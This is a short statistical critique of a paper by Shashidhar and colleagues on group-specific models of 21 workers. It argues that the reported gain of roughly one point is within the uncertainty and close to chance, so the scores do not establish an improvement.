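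If each group model was tested on its own group, the overall gain is between 0.6 and 1.1 points, depending on the size of the groups. The paper gives no interval and doesn't state how many test pairs the 21 workers had. Even if ρ for accuracy were only 0.01, unlimited pairs from 21 people would be equivalent to at most 2,100 independent pairs, so each score would still be uncertain by about 2 points either way. A paired comparison might be more precise, but it would need both models' results for each worker. All three scores are also close to chance, while baselines in other papers reached 60% to 68% on this dataset. Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the group models fit their workers better and call the work preliminary, but the three scores alone don't establish a gain.
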